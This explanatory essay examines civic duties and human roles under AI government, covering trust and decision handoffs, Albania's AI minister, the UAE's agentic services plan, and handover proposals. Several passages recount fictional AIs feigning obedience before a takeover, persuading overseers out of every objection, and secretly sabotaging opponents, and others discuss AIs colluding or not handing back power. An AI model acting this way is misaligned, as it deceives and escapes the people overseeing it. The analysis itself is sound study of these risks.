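# Civic duties and useful roles for people under government by AI

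## What does it mean for AI to govern, and what is a civic duty?

Under an AI government, AI systems in practice make the most important public decisions for a state, or for the world, regardless of who legally holds office. No country has such a government in 2026, but some writers expect one and a few recommend it. For instance, *AI 2040 Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks) until 2040. In the discussion of the scenario, one of its authors said that by the epilogue "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs".

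A civic duty is something a person owes as a member of a political community, such as obeying its laws or sitting on a jury. The familiar duties developed under governments staffed by people, who needed taxes, soldiers and jurors, and whom voters could sometimes remove. An AI government might need few of these things. Whether people would still owe these duties, and whether performing them would make any difference, depends largely on the kind of AI government and the kind of duty.

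### A scale of AI authority

Suppose a health ministry has to decide which hospitals to close. An AI system could stand in four different positions towards that decision.

The lowest level is *advice*, where the system writes a report and the minister reads it, challenges it and chooses. The next is *delegated administration*, where parliament or the minister sets the criteria and the budget, and the system applies them to each hospital and orders the closures itself. The third is *de facto decision with human sign-off*, where the system proposes both the criteria and the closures and the minister signs whatever it submits, though the decision is still legally hers. The highest is *formal rule*, where a statute gives the AI system the power to close hospitals without requiring human sign-off.

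Letting AI act, rather than only advise, is a big step in one respect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, points out that permission to act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of what follows, and removes a chance to review the action first. But lawyers have long experience with delegated power, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) looks to American administrative law, which covers what agencies may do with power lent by a legislature, for guidance on letting AI systems help govern AI. It concludes that delegation should supplement the legislature's own work rather than grant full power to an outside body. On that model, AI administrators would give reasons, follow set procedures and answer public comments, while people would decide questions such as the military use of autonomous AI, or at least closely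 direct the answers. Delegated administration within such limits is not yet AI government, because people still make the decisions that matter most.

AI government begins at the next step up the scale, which is hard to detect from outside because a minister who thinks carefully before approving each proposal leaves the same signatures as one who approves them all unread. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, call the second case nominal oversight, in which a person has the formal position of reviewer without the capacity or authority to contest the system's output. For oversight to be more than nominal, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. If any of these is missing, the ministry may have moved up the scale without a vote or an announcement.

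Formal office is the least reliable sign that an AI governs. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025, but this did not give the country an AI government. A state could have one without amending its constitution if its officials all signed the AI's decisions without reading them. Formal rule by AI would still raise legal problems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which deals with Australia, questions whether a constitution built on delegation to human actors lets a state transfer legislative, executive or judicial functions to autonomous systems that nobody can meaningfully oversee at scale.

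The scale applies only to public decisions. A machine can do a task entirely alone without governing anyone. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made this distinction in November 2026, during a public quarrel among AI executives over handing power to AI. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that a system that drives a car or designs a cancer drug is not "running the world".

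The scale also leaves out most of the ways in which one handoff, or transfer of important decisions from people to AI systems, can differ from another. *Handoff*, a reference entry last revised in August 2026, lists seven. The scale roughly measures only one of them, how closely people still scrutinise the AIs' decisions. The others are how much harm the AIs could do if they tried, who has handed over the decisions (one person, a company, a government or humanity), which decisions the AIs make, how capable they are, how easily people could reverse the handoff, and who knows about it. Reversibility matters a great deal for what citizens could still do, and so does knowledge, because people are unlikely to take back a power that they do not know they have lost.

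### Trust handoff and decision handoff

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes how much harm AI systems could do from how much they decide. A *trust handoff* has happened when AI systems could seize power or do grave harm if they chose, and people rely on them not to. A *decision handoff* has happened when the systems make the decisions themselves, or effectively do because the person formally "in the loop" does whatever they recommend. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, posted the piece in March 2026 as a rough draft for comment.

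People can hand off trust and decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer hands off trust when she lets an AI model write most of her code, knowing that it could insert security holes she would never notice. She hands off decisions too if she stops choosing how to structure the program and accepts every suggestion that does not look obviously bad within two seconds.

For large-scale examples, Kokotajlo uses *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast his group published in 2025. In September 2027 of the story, an AI called Agent-4, running as many thousands of copies, helps guard the network it runs on, advises the company that built it and designs its own successor. It seems loyal. If it is not, the company is probably doomed, and perhaps everyone else is too, so this is a trust handoff even though people still give the orders. By July 2028, in the branch where things go better, a later system called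 Safer-4 is under written instructions to obey an Oversight Committee of technology executives and government officials. Safer-4 negotiates a complicated treaty with its Chinese counterpart and carries it out, and the committee does not object. Each time members objected to something in the past, the system patiently explained why they were wrong and they came to agree, so their objections only caused delays.

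Nobody has overruled the committee, and Safer-4 would presumably obey if the committee refused. Kokotajlo compares the committee to a child king who leaves the kingdom to his grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but a foreigner trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's.

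The two handoffs can happen far apart. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the trust handoff comes around September 2027, but company heads and politicians keep arguing and giving orders for months afterwards. The AIs obey because pretending to be obedient is part of their strategy. The reverse case is harder to picture, because AIs would decide everything important while human monitors and other AIs watched them so well that no takeover could succeed. Kokotajlo therefore thinks that a decision handoff is strong evidence of a trust handoff but doesn't guarantee one. Trustworthiness also doesn't settle who should decide. A charity's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or resist dismissal, but still reject her because she would take the charity in a direction the board doesn't want.

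His group also guesses, without confidence, that powerful actors will hand off trust to AI too early and decisions too late, keeping a person in the loop long after people "mostly just get in the way". If so, some of the longest-lasting human roles will do more harm than good.

A reader objected under the post that both terms are "slippery" and nearly impossible to falsify. Kokotajlo had written that an ideal world might avoid trust handoff by having AIs watch one another, but he had also given such a system as an example of trust handoff. The reader added that the employees of any company could wreck it if they all decided to, and workers as a class could expropriate shareholders, but it would be odd to say that the shareholders had handed off trust to the working class. Terms this loose let a person defend the modest claim that AIs running an economy could take over if they all coordinated,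 then switch to the bold claim that a very risky handoff is inevitable. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight and how many checks remain, and whether one AI or many competing AIs hold power.

Kokotajlo replied that he liked the comparison with workers, was now "somewhat dissatisfied" with his own proposal, and would welcome better words. He did not accept that the concepts were unfalsifiable, though he agreed it would be nice if they were easier to measure.

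The objection seems more serious for trust handoff, which depends on what AIs could do in circumstances that nobody wants to try out. Decision handoff can at least be checked with the vizier test, but the test fails when king and vizier want the same things, because a forecast from either mind then comes out right. Similarly, a committee that never objects may have an AI that ignores it or one that serves it perfectly. The only way to tell is to see what happens to the proposals when the committee wants something else. Advice also makes the test harder to apply. Another reader imagined a president who makes every decision himself, but from briefings and analyses that an AI wrote, and suggested calling this an "epistemic handoff". On the scale of authority, the president is merely taking advice, though in practice the AI may be choosing for him.

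### Legitimacy, public acceptance, authority and accountability

If the vizier decides everything, he has power. Whether he should decide everything is a separate question, and people tend to mix up the words they use to discuss it.

*Legitimacy* here means the moral right to rule, while *public acceptance* means only that people go along with a ruler. Either can exist without the other. If a man in a reflective vest collects fees at a free car park and drivers pay him, he has their acceptance but no right to the money. A fairly elected council may have the right to set parking charges even if half the town refuses to pay them.

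*Authority* is the recognised power to make decisions that bind other people, usually because of an office. A club treasurer who rigged her election has authority for as long as the bank honours her signature, but she has no legitimacy. Engin and colleagues treat legality as necessary but not sufficient for a state's legitimacy. They also distinguish legitimacy from the practical ability to govern, and give a state that has the ability without the legitimacy as an example of "authoritarian efficiency".

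*Accountability* is a relation in which a power-holder must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A referee in a Sunday football league has legitimate authority on the pitch, but he is accountable to no one if nobody ever reviews his matches. A parking meter can print a full record of every charge, but it can't be held responsible for a wrong one. Engin and colleagues would call a system with such records answerable but not accountable, because they think accountability needs a human agent or institution that others can sanction, remove or overrule. Their reason is that authorising someone to act is a relation between human beings. They leave open whether people judge better than machines.

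In a parliamentary state, that relation runs from civil servant to minister to parliament to voters. Their example of how it can fail is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Officials gradually removed human review of the notices, hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

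### Five kinds of civic duty

Philosophers write mostly about political obligation, the moral duty, if there is one, to obey and support one's state. Civic duties are broader, and one can sort them by what a person must do to fulfill them.

The simplest kind of civic duty is obeying, such as stopping at red lights, complying with a court order or staying at home in a quarantine. A second is contributing resources, mainly by paying taxes. A third is serving, which means giving time and labour as a conscript or juror, or by filling sandbags in a flood. A fourth is taking part in decisions by voting, standing for office or joining a citizens' assembly, where ordinary people chosen by lot deliberate on a public question. The fifth is watching or resisting power, as when a clerk reports a bribe or a soldier refuses an unlawful order.

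Some of these duties are legal and others only moral, and this varies by country. Voting, for example, is required by law in Australia but not in the United States. The kinds of duty can also conflict, as they do for the soldier, and they make sense under different conditions. Obeying and paying can make sense under almost any ruler whose rules do some good. Taking part can affect a result only before it is settled, and watching protects people only if someone can act on what the watcher finds.

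One task can belong to several kinds, and jury service belongs to all five. A juror obeys the law by answering the summons. She gives up days of work, often for less than her usual pay, which is both a contribution and a service. She takes part in a decision that can send someone to prison. She also checks the state's power, because prosecutors cannot convict without persuading a group of people who do not work for them. An English jury can acquit against the evidence, and since Bushel's Case in 1670 judges have had no power to punish jurors for doing so.

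If an AI system worked out the verdict in a court and the jurors signed it, they would still be summoned, lose wages and serve long days. But unless they would actually refuse to sign a bad verdict, they would no longer help decide the case or act as a check on the prosecutors, and a count of the hours they served would not show that loss.

### Three separate questions

Whether AI may rule is a question about legitimacy. Engin and colleagues hold that some decisions are legitimate only if a human authority is present in the act of deciding, however good the system's output. These are decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. People who think that good results can justify a government will disagree.

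Whether an AI has the right to rule does not settle what people would owe. People can have good reason to obey rules from a ruler with no right to make them. For example, a usurper's traffic laws still keep drivers alive. People might also owe little to a legitimate ruler that needed nothing from them.

A role is useful if something of public value depends on whether people perform it, and how well. It is for show if everything would turn out the same without them. By that measure, the members of the Oversight Committee are a useful safeguard even in years when they refuse nothing, as long as they would recognise a bad treaty and refuse it. The trouble in Kokotajlo's story is that they have stopped expecting to be right. Whether a role is useful is also a separate question from whether anyone has a duty to perform it. A person can owe attendance at an empty ceremony, or do valuable work that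 nobody has a right to demand of her.

Nardo (2026), in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, doubts that such work would be scarce and expects people to be "pretty busy after handoff", especially those who now work on making superintelligence go well. He also thinks *handback*, the return of decisions from AI systems to people, is likely enough that nobody should dismantle human decision-making institutions in the meantime. On that view, a role could be worth keeping even if it adds nothing to today's decisions, because people may need the skill later.

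## What forms could government by AI take, and what would each leave to people?

### Albania's minister and the Emirates' agents

Two governments have announced something that sounds like rule by AI. The first was Albania's, in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a cabinet that included an AI system, Diella, as a minister. Diella had begun earlier that year as a virtual assistant that helped people find documents on e-Albania, the government's online portal. Its new job was to fight corruption in public procurement, and Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*.

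Diella's legal status is doubtful. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be citizens, over 18 and mentally competent. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, a briefing by the law firm Akin, therefore treats the appointment as symbolic. The German broadcaster DW quoted Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, as saying that an "AI minister" has no constitutional basis because "minister" implies a physical person who answers to citizens. Channels TV reported that the opposition leader, Sali Berisha, asked who would control Diella and promised to go to the Constitutional Court.

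In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials of AKSHI, the state agency that runs e-Albania and Diella. Prosecutors reportedly suspect irregularities in tenders for digital infrastructure, the kind of problem Diella was supposed to prevent. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, has sued for €1 million. She says she agreed to their use for a year in the portal's chatbot, and that nobody told her they would be used for a cabinet minister.

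It's unclear whether Diella has ever decided anything. An IT expert told Shehu that there is no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker behind the avatar, and the government has given no details of how people supervise it. As far as anyone can tell, Albanian officials still make every decision they made before and have the same opportunities for corruption. If Diella did award contracts one day, whoever controlled AKSHI would probably control Diella.

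The second announcement, from the United Arab Emirates, probably matters more. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, said that half of the government's sectors and services would move to "agentic" AI within two years. Agentic systems carry out a series of actions towards a goal instead of answering one question at a time. The official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making".

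In June the minister in charge of the UAE's agentic AI project put the target at half of federal "operations, procedures and services", according to Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026). The percentage doesn't show how much power would move, because renewing a trade licence and cancelling a resident's visa could each count as one service. The first phase covers services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a later release from the Dubai Media Office also describes a programme to train 80,000 federal employees.

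Policy would stay with the Cabinet and the ruling families, who can presumably also stop the project. This is delegated administration on the scale of AI authority, at least formally. More than 100 officials met in August to begin the next stage under the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026).

Two details in the April text make it less certain that people will lead. First, the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new system, so a minister who has an official read every visa refusal will look slow next to one who doesn't. Second, the text doesn't provide for appeal to a person or for human override of an agent's decision. The Cabinet also approved a policy that makes digital records the official source of core data, so a resident whose record is wrong would need someone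 with the power to correct it. The Emirates may well provide such a person, as most administrations do, but under the plan as announced, residents have little to do except apply, supply information and wait.

### An army, a president and a parliament

Neither government proposes to let AI rule. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, comes much closer in "Against Against Handover", an October 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Handover, as he defends it, puts human interests first and holds that AIs in positions of control might serve them well. He distinguishes it from "successionism", the view that AIs should replace people as rulers even at people's expense. The post sets out proposals in order of strength, and the three weakest keep institutions that voters today would recognise.

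The first, "Kemalist AI", concerns the army. If AI systems replace soldiers, they have to take orders from someone, and that person no longer needs to worry that the troops will refuse to join a coup. Requiring several people to approve each order doesn't solve this, Alexander points out, because the President, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, could set up an oligarchy together. He also considers a system in which 51% of voters approve every military order with their own digital keys, but thinks nobody is likely to build it. He proposes making the armed AIs loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group.

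The name presumably comes from Turkey, where army officers saw themselves as guardians of the republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded, and more than once removed elected governments in the republic's name. Elected politicians would still pass laws, raise taxes and choose which hospitals to close, while the AIs would decide only whether an order is compatible with democracy. The Turkish history suggests that this can be hard to judge. An order to arrest the opposition is clearly incompatible, but a president might postpone an election for three months during an epidemic, or voters might approve a referendum that abolishes term limits. The armed AIs would have the last word on whether democracy allows this, since any group of people who could overrule them could also use them for a coup.

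In Kokotajlo's terms, this would be an almost complete trust handoff with very little decision handoff. Citizens would keep nearly all their present duties except military service. Machines would take over that service, including the soldier's duty to refuse an unlawful order.

Alexander's second proposal, "President Claude", starts from the complaint that an incorruptible army would still protect corrupt lawmakers, who might win elections with AI-made propaganda. The smallest remedy he can think of is a constitutional amendment that allows an AI to run for president. He imagines a 2028 ballot with JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and "Claude 10", a perfectly aligned future version of Anthropic's AI model. By assumption, it cannot lie, wants nothing for itself, consults people wiser than it on a given matter, and has thoughtful views about when to follow its conscience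 and when to defer to the public. He asks whether the reader would vote for it.

Such an amendment would change only who may hold the office. Congress could still refuse the president money, override its vetoes and impeach it. Courts could strike down its orders, and voters could choose someone else four years later. Citizens would therefore keep voting, campaigning, running for every office including the presidency, and sitting on juries.

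This is a generous list of checks, but they work only if people want to use them. A senator who thought Claude 10 was wrong about a treaty might be persuaded otherwise as easily as the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*. The two-term limit would also be awkward to apply, because Claude 11 might be a new candidate or the old president after further training. In either case, the company that trained it could have more influence over the presidency than a political party has now. Alexander adds this proposal to the first one, so the commander-in-chief and the army might both be AI systems with similar training.

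His third proposal, "Parliament of Angels", would replace elected representatives altogether. Each citizen would have a personal AI that negotiates and votes for her. (The writer Gwern has called a related idea "guardian angels".) The citizen could train her AI by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming her favourite pundit and the few points on which they disagree. It would then vote as she would if she were cleverer, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours bargaining with everyone else's AIs.

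Alexander wants to avoid the faults of both representative democracy, where representatives may be corrupt or out of touch, and direct democracy, where voters don't have time to read the bills. He gives the made-up example of a California ballot measure, the End Homelessness Act, which spends one cent on homelessness and, in a passage near the bottom, $10 billion on a special interest. A personal AI would read the whole measure, including that passage.

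Each citizen could override her AI and vote directly on any issue she cared about, but doing so would make it harder for her AI to bargain. Suppose a woman's AI promises to support a dam in return for votes for a bus line to her town, and she then votes against the dam herself. The AIs on the other side lose the vote they were promised. Next time they will offer her AI less, or insist on terms that lapse if she interferes. One override among millions of votes would also not change the result. Citizens could overrule the AIs only collectively, and only if a great many of them noticed the same law before it passed. Those who didn't override their AIs would take part by describing their preferences accurately, which could take as little as an evening. How faithfully the AIs would follow those descriptions is a separate problem.

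Alexander is willing to consider going much further. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, an essay against handover, Despain Zhou (2026) reports him as writing that people should give an AI of godlike intelligence and benevolence just one instruction: "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." Giving that instruction would be humanity's only act of government.

### Votes for digital minds, and a bargain over space

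*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026) proposes a larger handoff than an AI president. It would give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason about moral philosophy and sometimes change their values as a result, and it describes what people should check before the handoff. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

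He sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions, and four of them concern the AIs' values:

- Alignment. There should be strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives, either from consistent good behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved or from research that examines their internal workings directly.
- Philosophical aptitude. The AIs should want to find moral truths and should sometimes hold views that people don't. One test would be to survey professional philosophers on whether the AIs do philosophy better than the best humans.
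- No lock-in. They should remain willing to revise their values, and should not try to make their present ones permanent.
- Coherence. Their preferences should be stable and should change only for good reasons. Current AIs fail this, in his view.
- Intelligence. Slightly superhuman AIs might make some important decisions, but only immensely superior ones should make most of them.
- Testing. AIs should first do well at something with lower stakes, such as running a company, and there should be a period in which high-stakes decisions come mostly from people in consultation with AI.

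These conditions would create a lot of useful work for people, but mostly for philosophers, AI researchers and officials, and mostly before the handoff. They are also hard to apply. An AI that changes its moral views may have made progress or gone wrong, and the people checking it would by assumption be worse at moral philosophy than it is. The essay's answer is to establish the AIs' philosophical ability first and then ask them, which works only if the first step succeeds.

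Once the conditions hold, one way to hand off government would be to give the vote to digital minds, meaning AI systems with welfare of their own, if such systems can exist. They could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions, even if people kept the vote. Bentham's Bulldog regards this as an ordinary extension of liberal rights. If there were ten digital voters for every human one, people would cast about 9% of the votes. The essay cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, with a warning not to take the number too literally. Well before the ratio got that high, a person's vote would almost never affect the result, though voting would take as much time as it does now.

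A government would also need to decide who counts as one voter, because a company might be able to run a million copies of an AI that supports it just before an election. The essay says the production of new AIs should be regulated, mainly to stop companies or governments from making AIs that serve their own narrow interests. Under this arrangement, whoever wrote those rules would also be deciding who the voters are.

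People would have no regular veto. The essay compares such a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. It proposes two safeguards instead. Governments could require the leading AIs from several companies to agree on a plan before anyone acts on it, while human and AI investigators check that the systems aren't colluding. And if the handoff comes early, there should be a legal process for people to take back control, similar to a constitutional convention. Ordinary citizens would have more to do in that process than in anything else the essay proposes, though the result would take effect only if the AIs complied with it.

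A bargain is also possible with people who would dislike the AIs' moral conclusions. Humans would get "unfettered control over the solar system" and a large share of resources, and AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. The idea is that most people care about what happens on and around Earth, while on some moral theories most of what matters is very far away and would take a very long time to reach. Each side would therefore give up what it values least. People would presumably still object if the AIs filled distant galaxies with torture chambers.

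For an ordinary citizen this looks like a much smaller change than an AI president. People would still run schools, courts, taxes and elections on Earth, and their decisions would stand even when the AIs thought them mistaken. But the bargain is hard to reconcile with votes for digital minds. If digital minds living on Earth could vote in its elections, people would soon lose control of the solar system as well, but excluding them would deny them the political rights the essay advocates. The arrangement would also depend on the AIs' goodwill, because AIs with the resources of many galaxies could break the agreement whenever they liked, and no human court could do much about it.

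### Rule that nobody chose

All of these proposals assume that somebody makes a decision, such as passing an amendment or extending the franchise, but AI rule could also arrive without one. Officials might rely on AI recommendations a little more each year, because the recommendations are good and checking them takes time, until hardly anyone remembers how to do the work differently. Bentham's Bulldog compares a gradual handoff to the way each generation takes over from the one before, which also happens without any deliberate choice. He still expects moments for discrete decisions, since AIs would at some point need control over the legal system. That seems right about formal rule, but AIs could govern in practice for years before any such moment came.

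Isaac Asimov wrote the classic version in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*. Four computers, the Machines, plan production for the four regions of the world, and their design prevents them from harming humanity. People still hold all the offices, including that of World Coordinator. When small errors turn up in the plans, the Coordinator suspects members of an anti-Machine society of disobeying instructions, and he wants to ban it. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him a ban is unnecessary because the Machines already allow for disobedience in their calculations. They make the errors on purpose, each just large enough to remove an opponent from an influential job. The Coordinator is horrified, but Calvin thinks this may be wonderful, because war is over and only the Machines are now "inevitable".

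Asimov's Machines are benevolent, and nobody in the story has lost a legal right. Officials still govern and opponents still resist, but the Machines account for both in their calculations. They would still have ruled if the Coordinator had gone ahead with his ban. Of the arrangements in this section, this one would make it hardest for a citizen to find out whether her efforts had any effect, because she would still receive ballot papers and jury summonses.

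Some people who build AI expect a similar outcome, though they didn't want it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other once superintelligence exists. In November 2026 several prominent figures in the industry publicly rejected the idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that rejecting it is enough. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know handover is unpopular but have no better plan. He knows of only one alternative that is no worse, which is not to build superintelligence.

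He also quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and who says organisations end up "giving more of oneself" to AI whatever their original goal. The claim comes from a social media post rather than a study, but it describes the mechanism fairly well, and a government that assesses its ministers on how fast they adopt AI would add to the pressure to hand over more. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants AI companies to report to the government how much of the relevant work they have automated, which would at least make this kind of handoff easier to notice. Public bodies could publish similar figures, such as how often officials changed what the system proposed.

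### Handoffs with a limit

Unlike a drift, a deliberate handoff to AIs could have an end date and a short list of goals. AIs might take charge during an emergency, for instance if another superintelligence was out of control, and do only what was needed to end the danger, prevent coups and protect public debate from superhuman persuasion. They would avoid rapid technological change and large increases in their own abilities. They would also leave questions such as how to settle space until people had thought about them for longer. When their period in charge ended, the AIs would return decisions to people.

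The AIs might hand power back early if they concluded that the handoff had been a mistake or had lacked broad enough consent. They might also hand it back if they found that they couldn't finish the job without becoming more capable than anyone could safely trust.

In the meantime the AIs might be weak in some fields, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, and would consult human experts, who would in effect work as their assistants. Because the AIs would be trying to act on widely shared values, they would also need to ask ordinary people what those values were, show them possible plans and consider their objections. Other people would keep parliaments, courts and ministries ready for when the AIs hand back power.

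A temporary AI government would resemble the Roman republic's office of dictator. In an emergency, a consul could name a dictator to take command for a particular task, and he was supposed to step down when he finished it, or after six months at most. This worked for a long time, but Sulla later took the office without a time limit and Caesar took it for life. Rome had no good way to remove a dictator who controlled the army. The AI government would have the same weakness, especially if the armed forces also consisted of AI systems. Unless people kept some means of enforcing the end date, they would be relying on the AIs to give up power voluntarily.

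*AI 2040: Plan A* limits government by AI at the start, by delaying the handoff. Alexander, who wrote some of it, calls it a wish list rather than a prediction in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Its "linchpin" is a joint American and Chinese regime for regulating AI, and the story assumes that the United States makes only good choices. Until the AIs take over, the decisive work would be fairly traditional. Governments would have to notice the danger, negotiate with a rival and keep to the agreement for more than a decade, and American voters would have to keep electing leaders who wanted to do these things.

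### Who decides, who can overrule and what is left

The last column below lists what people could still do under each arrangement, whether or not it would make any difference.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can overrule | What is left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania's AI minister | Officials, as far as the public evidence goes | The prime minister, parliament and the courts | Everything they did before |
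| The Emirates' agentic services | The Cabinet sets policy, and AI agents would handle up to half of services | The Cabinet; the announcement has no route for residents | Setting policy, managing the agents, applying for services |
| Armed AIs loyal to democracy | Elected politicians, except on whether an order is compatible with democracy | Nobody, on that one question | All ordinary politics, but no military service |
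| An elected AI president | The AI, within the powers of the office | Congress, the courts, and voters at the next election | Voting, standing for office, legislating, jury service |
| Personal AI representatives | The AIs, by negotiating and voting | Each citizen for her own vote; the result changes only if many act together | Describing their preferences, watching for laws to override |
| Votes for digital minds | A mostly digital electorate | That electorate; people only through a legal process for retaking control, if one exists | Testing the AIs beforehand, investigating collusion, casting a small share of the votes |
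| The solar-system bargain | People near Earth, AIs everywhere else | People near Earth, for as long as the AIs keep the agreement | Nearly all of present-day government |
| Drift | AIs in practice, officials in law | Officials in law, perhaps nobody in practice | Every office and ceremony, with uncertain effect |
| Temporary handoff | AIs, on a short list of goals | Uncertain until the AIs hand back | Advising the AIs, explaining human values, keeping institutions ready |

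## Would better decisions make rule by AI legitimate?

Suppose engineers have built a governing AI that has no hidden aims, cares about people, and makes better decisions than any minister, judge or electorate. Hospital waiting lists are short, taxes are fair and wars are rare. Many objections to rule by AI would then lose their force, because they are objections to a dangerous or incompetent AI. But someone could still ask what gives this AI the right to rule.

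Instrumentalists think that good results are what justify a form of government. Proceduralists think that how a government makes its decisions, and who makes them, also matters in itself. Most people probably believe some of each. If a judge convicted a man of theft without a trial and happened to be right, they might be glad the thief was off the streets but still think the judge had no right to convict him.

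### Government as a service

Scott Alexander's defence of handover on Astral Codex Ten is mostly instrumentalist. He attributes the instinct against AI rulers to a nationalist idea of the state as the expression of a people's life, with a leader who is one of their own. He prefers the liberal view, in which the state helps individuals pursue their own goals by providing services such as coordination, public order and redistribution. He admits that this may make the state sound less sacred than he intends. If robots collect rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, cities will eventually use robots, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He adds that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama can't have cared much about having a president who looked like them. They presumably wanted competence and good judgement, and his argument assumes that the AI has more of both.

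The comparison with rubbish collection leaves out a lot of what governments do. Unlike rubbish collectors, whom a city can replace if it dislikes them, a legislature can set its own charges and imprison people who refuse to pay. Redistribution is also an odd service, because people who agree on what a clean street looks like may disagree about how much the rich should pay.

Alexander's AI president avoids part of this problem because voters elect it. But then its claim to office rests on the election as well as on its superior judgement. If only results mattered, an AI that narrowly lost to a worse candidate would still have a good claim to take office, and probably few of its own voters would accept that claim.

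Bentham's Bulldog responds more directly to the complaint that AI rule would disenfranchise people. He points out that hardly anyone objects to denying children the vote, or to electing representatives instead of deciding every question directly. He adds that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments to develop, and that most voters know little about what they vote on. He finds it plausible that taking part in democracy is valuable only for its effects, though he says he can't discuss the literature in detail.

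None of his examples is much like permanent rule by AI. Children grow up and get the vote, and representatives have to stand for re-election. Voters influence how much public money goes to cancer research instead of schools, even though they don't choose cancer drugs.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if most future minds are digital, and human voters would neglect them, then a government run by people could disenfranchise far more beings than one run by AIs. He thinks that billions of beings might benefit for each person who lost a say in government. He compares this to taking away one person's vote to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent.

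Most people would probably make that trade. But the person who lost her vote would still have a complaint, and she could reasonably ask for her vote back once the danger had passed. High stakes can justify overriding someone's claim to a say, but that doesn't mean she never had a claim. The argument also works only if digital minds can have welfare and AIs would care about it more than people do, and nobody yet knows whether both are true.

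He also suggests that if disenfranchising people is wrong, AIs that are better at moral reasoning will notice this and leave more decisions to people. That may be true of the AI in this section, but it makes the AI the judge of its own right to rule. Being willing to give up power if it decides it should doesn't give the AI a right to hold that power in the first place.

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that governs by its own judgements about justice and the common good and considers citizens' preferences only when it thinks they are relevant. Instrumentalists, who judge forms of government by their results, can object that present systems are biased and easy to hack, or that advanced ones might manipulate people. But Lechterman argues that once engineers overcome these problems, a consistent instrumentalist has to regard handing decisions to the algocrat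 as a moral obligation, not just an attractive option.

### Raz's test, applied to a tax and a constitution

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more careful version of the argument from results in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to his *normal justification thesis*, the usual way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that this person would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the other's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

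The reasons a ruler helps someone act on must be that person's own. A ruler gains no authority over a farmer by helping him serve the ruler's ambitions. A person who accepts a directive as binding also lets it replace her own weighing of the reasons it covers, rather than treating it as one more reason to weigh. A climber on a glacier is more likely to get down alive if she follows her guide's route than if she picks her own, but she loses most of the benefit if she reconsiders the route at every crevasse.

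Raz spelled out a second condition in a 2006 article, "The Problem of Authority". It must be better, on the matter in question, to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without the help of an authority. A very good matchmaker might find a woman a better husband than she would find alone, but most people think it is more important that she chooses for herself.

Authority of this kind can cover some people and subjects but not others. In Raz's example, an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even though her neighbours are. He thinks governments commonly claim more authority than they have. An AI that made better decisions than everyone would have fewer such gaps in its authority, because no pharmacologist would judge drug safety better than it did.

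Suppose the AI sets each household's income tax. Maria has good reason to pay a fair share of what schools and hospitals cost, but she can't work out her share without knowing other people's incomes and what they will pay, and she might be tempted to underestimate it. If the AI's figure is likely to be closer than hers, Raz's first condition holds. The second does too, because there isn't much value in people deciding their own tax bills. The AI would then have authority over the amount, even if nobody had elected it, and Maria shouldn't deduct the part she thinks will be spent on a pointless motorway.

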